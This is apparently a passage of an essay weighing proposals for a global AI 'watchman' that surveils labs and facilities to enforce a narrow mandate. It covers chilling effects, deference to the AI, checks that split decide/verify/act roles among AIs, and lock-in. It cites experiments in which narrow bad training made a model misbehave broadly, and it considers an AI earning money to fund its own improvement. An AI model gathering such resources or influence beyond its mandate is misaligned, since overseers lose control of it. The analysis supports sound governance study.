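All of this depends on the watchman knowing a great deal. To warn a laboratory in time, it must see what the laboratory is doing, perhaps before the researchers understand it themselves. Forethought thinks a watchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system and audit how people use computing power. More information would reduce mistakes such as taking a vaccine for a weapon, but the Wikipedia figures after the Snowden leaks suggest that some people avoid lawful activities when they know someone is watching.

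One commenter on the forum post proposed an AI inspector that would search a house for biological weapons, report only on weapons, and then have its memory wiped. A human inspector would remember whatever else was in the house, so using an AI might justify wider searches than people would accept from the police. Another commenter replied that people would by default distrust the claim that the inspector worked this way, and that once such searches existed, someone would be tempted to use them for other purposes. The proposal would limit what the inspector could reveal, but it would reduce overcompliance only if people could confirm that the memory had been wiped, and it would do little for those who dislike being seen.

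People might also fail to understand the watchman's reasons, which is mainly why Rost doubts that its rule could be legitimate. But they may not need to understand its reasons to predict its decisions. Sailors can rely on a tide table without knowing how it was calculated, because it has been right many times. Similarly, a company could learn from a long list of past decisions which fermentation plants the watchman permits. Such a list would be much less useful to a country drafting a constitution, since few past cases would closely resemble its own.

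Accurate judgments would not prevent people from deferring to what they think the watchman wants. If it had no wishes outside its mandate, there would be nothing to defer to, and Yudkowsky's comparison with physical law would hold. One commenter doubted that anyone could build such a narrow mind. In experiments, training an AI to behave badly in one narrow way sometimes made it behave badly in general, and the commenter inferred that a watchman trained to be good would pick up many other values too. The countries choosing it could not then trust it to be politically neutral.

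The watchman's other activities could make this worse. Under the proposal, it could earn money in the world economy to pay for its own improvement, and its customers and competitors might treat it more gently than they would an ordinary company. People would also want the advice of the most capable mind in existence on schools and taxes, and a politician who rejected that advice would have to explain why. Even if it refused to comment on anything outside its mandate, people might look for hints of its wishes in its purchases, as Finnish politicians found hints of Soviet wishes in ordinary newspaper articles. Having separate AIs give advice and do business would reduce the problem, as long as people believed those AIs did not speak for the watchman.

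### The safeguards in the proposals

The forum post predicts disputes about what the watchman's duties mean and suggests several ways to settle them. A panel of people, AIs or people assisted by AI could decide, much as courts interpret statutes. The watchman could also simulate a panel and follow the agreement the panel would reach, or do whatever would be required by a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their power.

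Some of these methods would be much easier to predict than others. A real panel could hold hearings and publish its reasons, so that one decision could guide many later plans. A simulated panel would be faster, but nobody outside could watch it deliberate. The bargain among world powers would be the worst method for small countries, because they would have to guess what stronger countries wanted, and the law would change as power shifted. Defining the limit that way would bring back much of the deference to great powers that a ban on invasions was supposed to make unnecessary.

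Changing the watchman's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the major powers. The author wants the rules to leave those powers unnamed, since the United States and China might no longer matter in 100 years. Requiring consensus would keep the mandate from gradually expanding, but it would also let a single power preserve a bad rule that benefited it. The author also considers dividing the work, so that one AI decides what to do, another checks that the action is within the mandate, and a third carries it out. This could make a breach less likely, but it would not clarify a vague duty for the people trying to obey it.

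Time limits vary widely. Goertzel chose 200 years, which he called a somewhat arbitrary number, while *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* includes a version that would hold back superintelligence forever. Forethought's watchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Most of the lives in the universe might come after that point, so the proposal could leave most people free of surveillance, though it would not help the many generations before then.

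Forethought acknowledges that its plan would lock in a set of rules, and that a flaw shared by every watchman could endanger every colony at once. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make a flaw in at least one of them more likely. Forethought would not trust any present government with such surveillance, because a system for finding terrorists could also be used to find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits. Without strong guarantees that a watchman would enforce only its narrow code, Forethought would probably oppose the scheme.

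This demanding condition addresses one of the main reasons people might fear a watchman. A government that could verify the guarantee would not have to wonder whether it might lose a laboratory for criticizing the watchman. But a proof that a program obeys its specification is only as informative as the specification. Engineers could perhaps state precisely that no probe may leave without a watchman, and prove that the system enforces this and nothing more. They could not do the same for astronomical suffering until someone had defined it, so by Forethought's own test that prohibition would have to be postponed.
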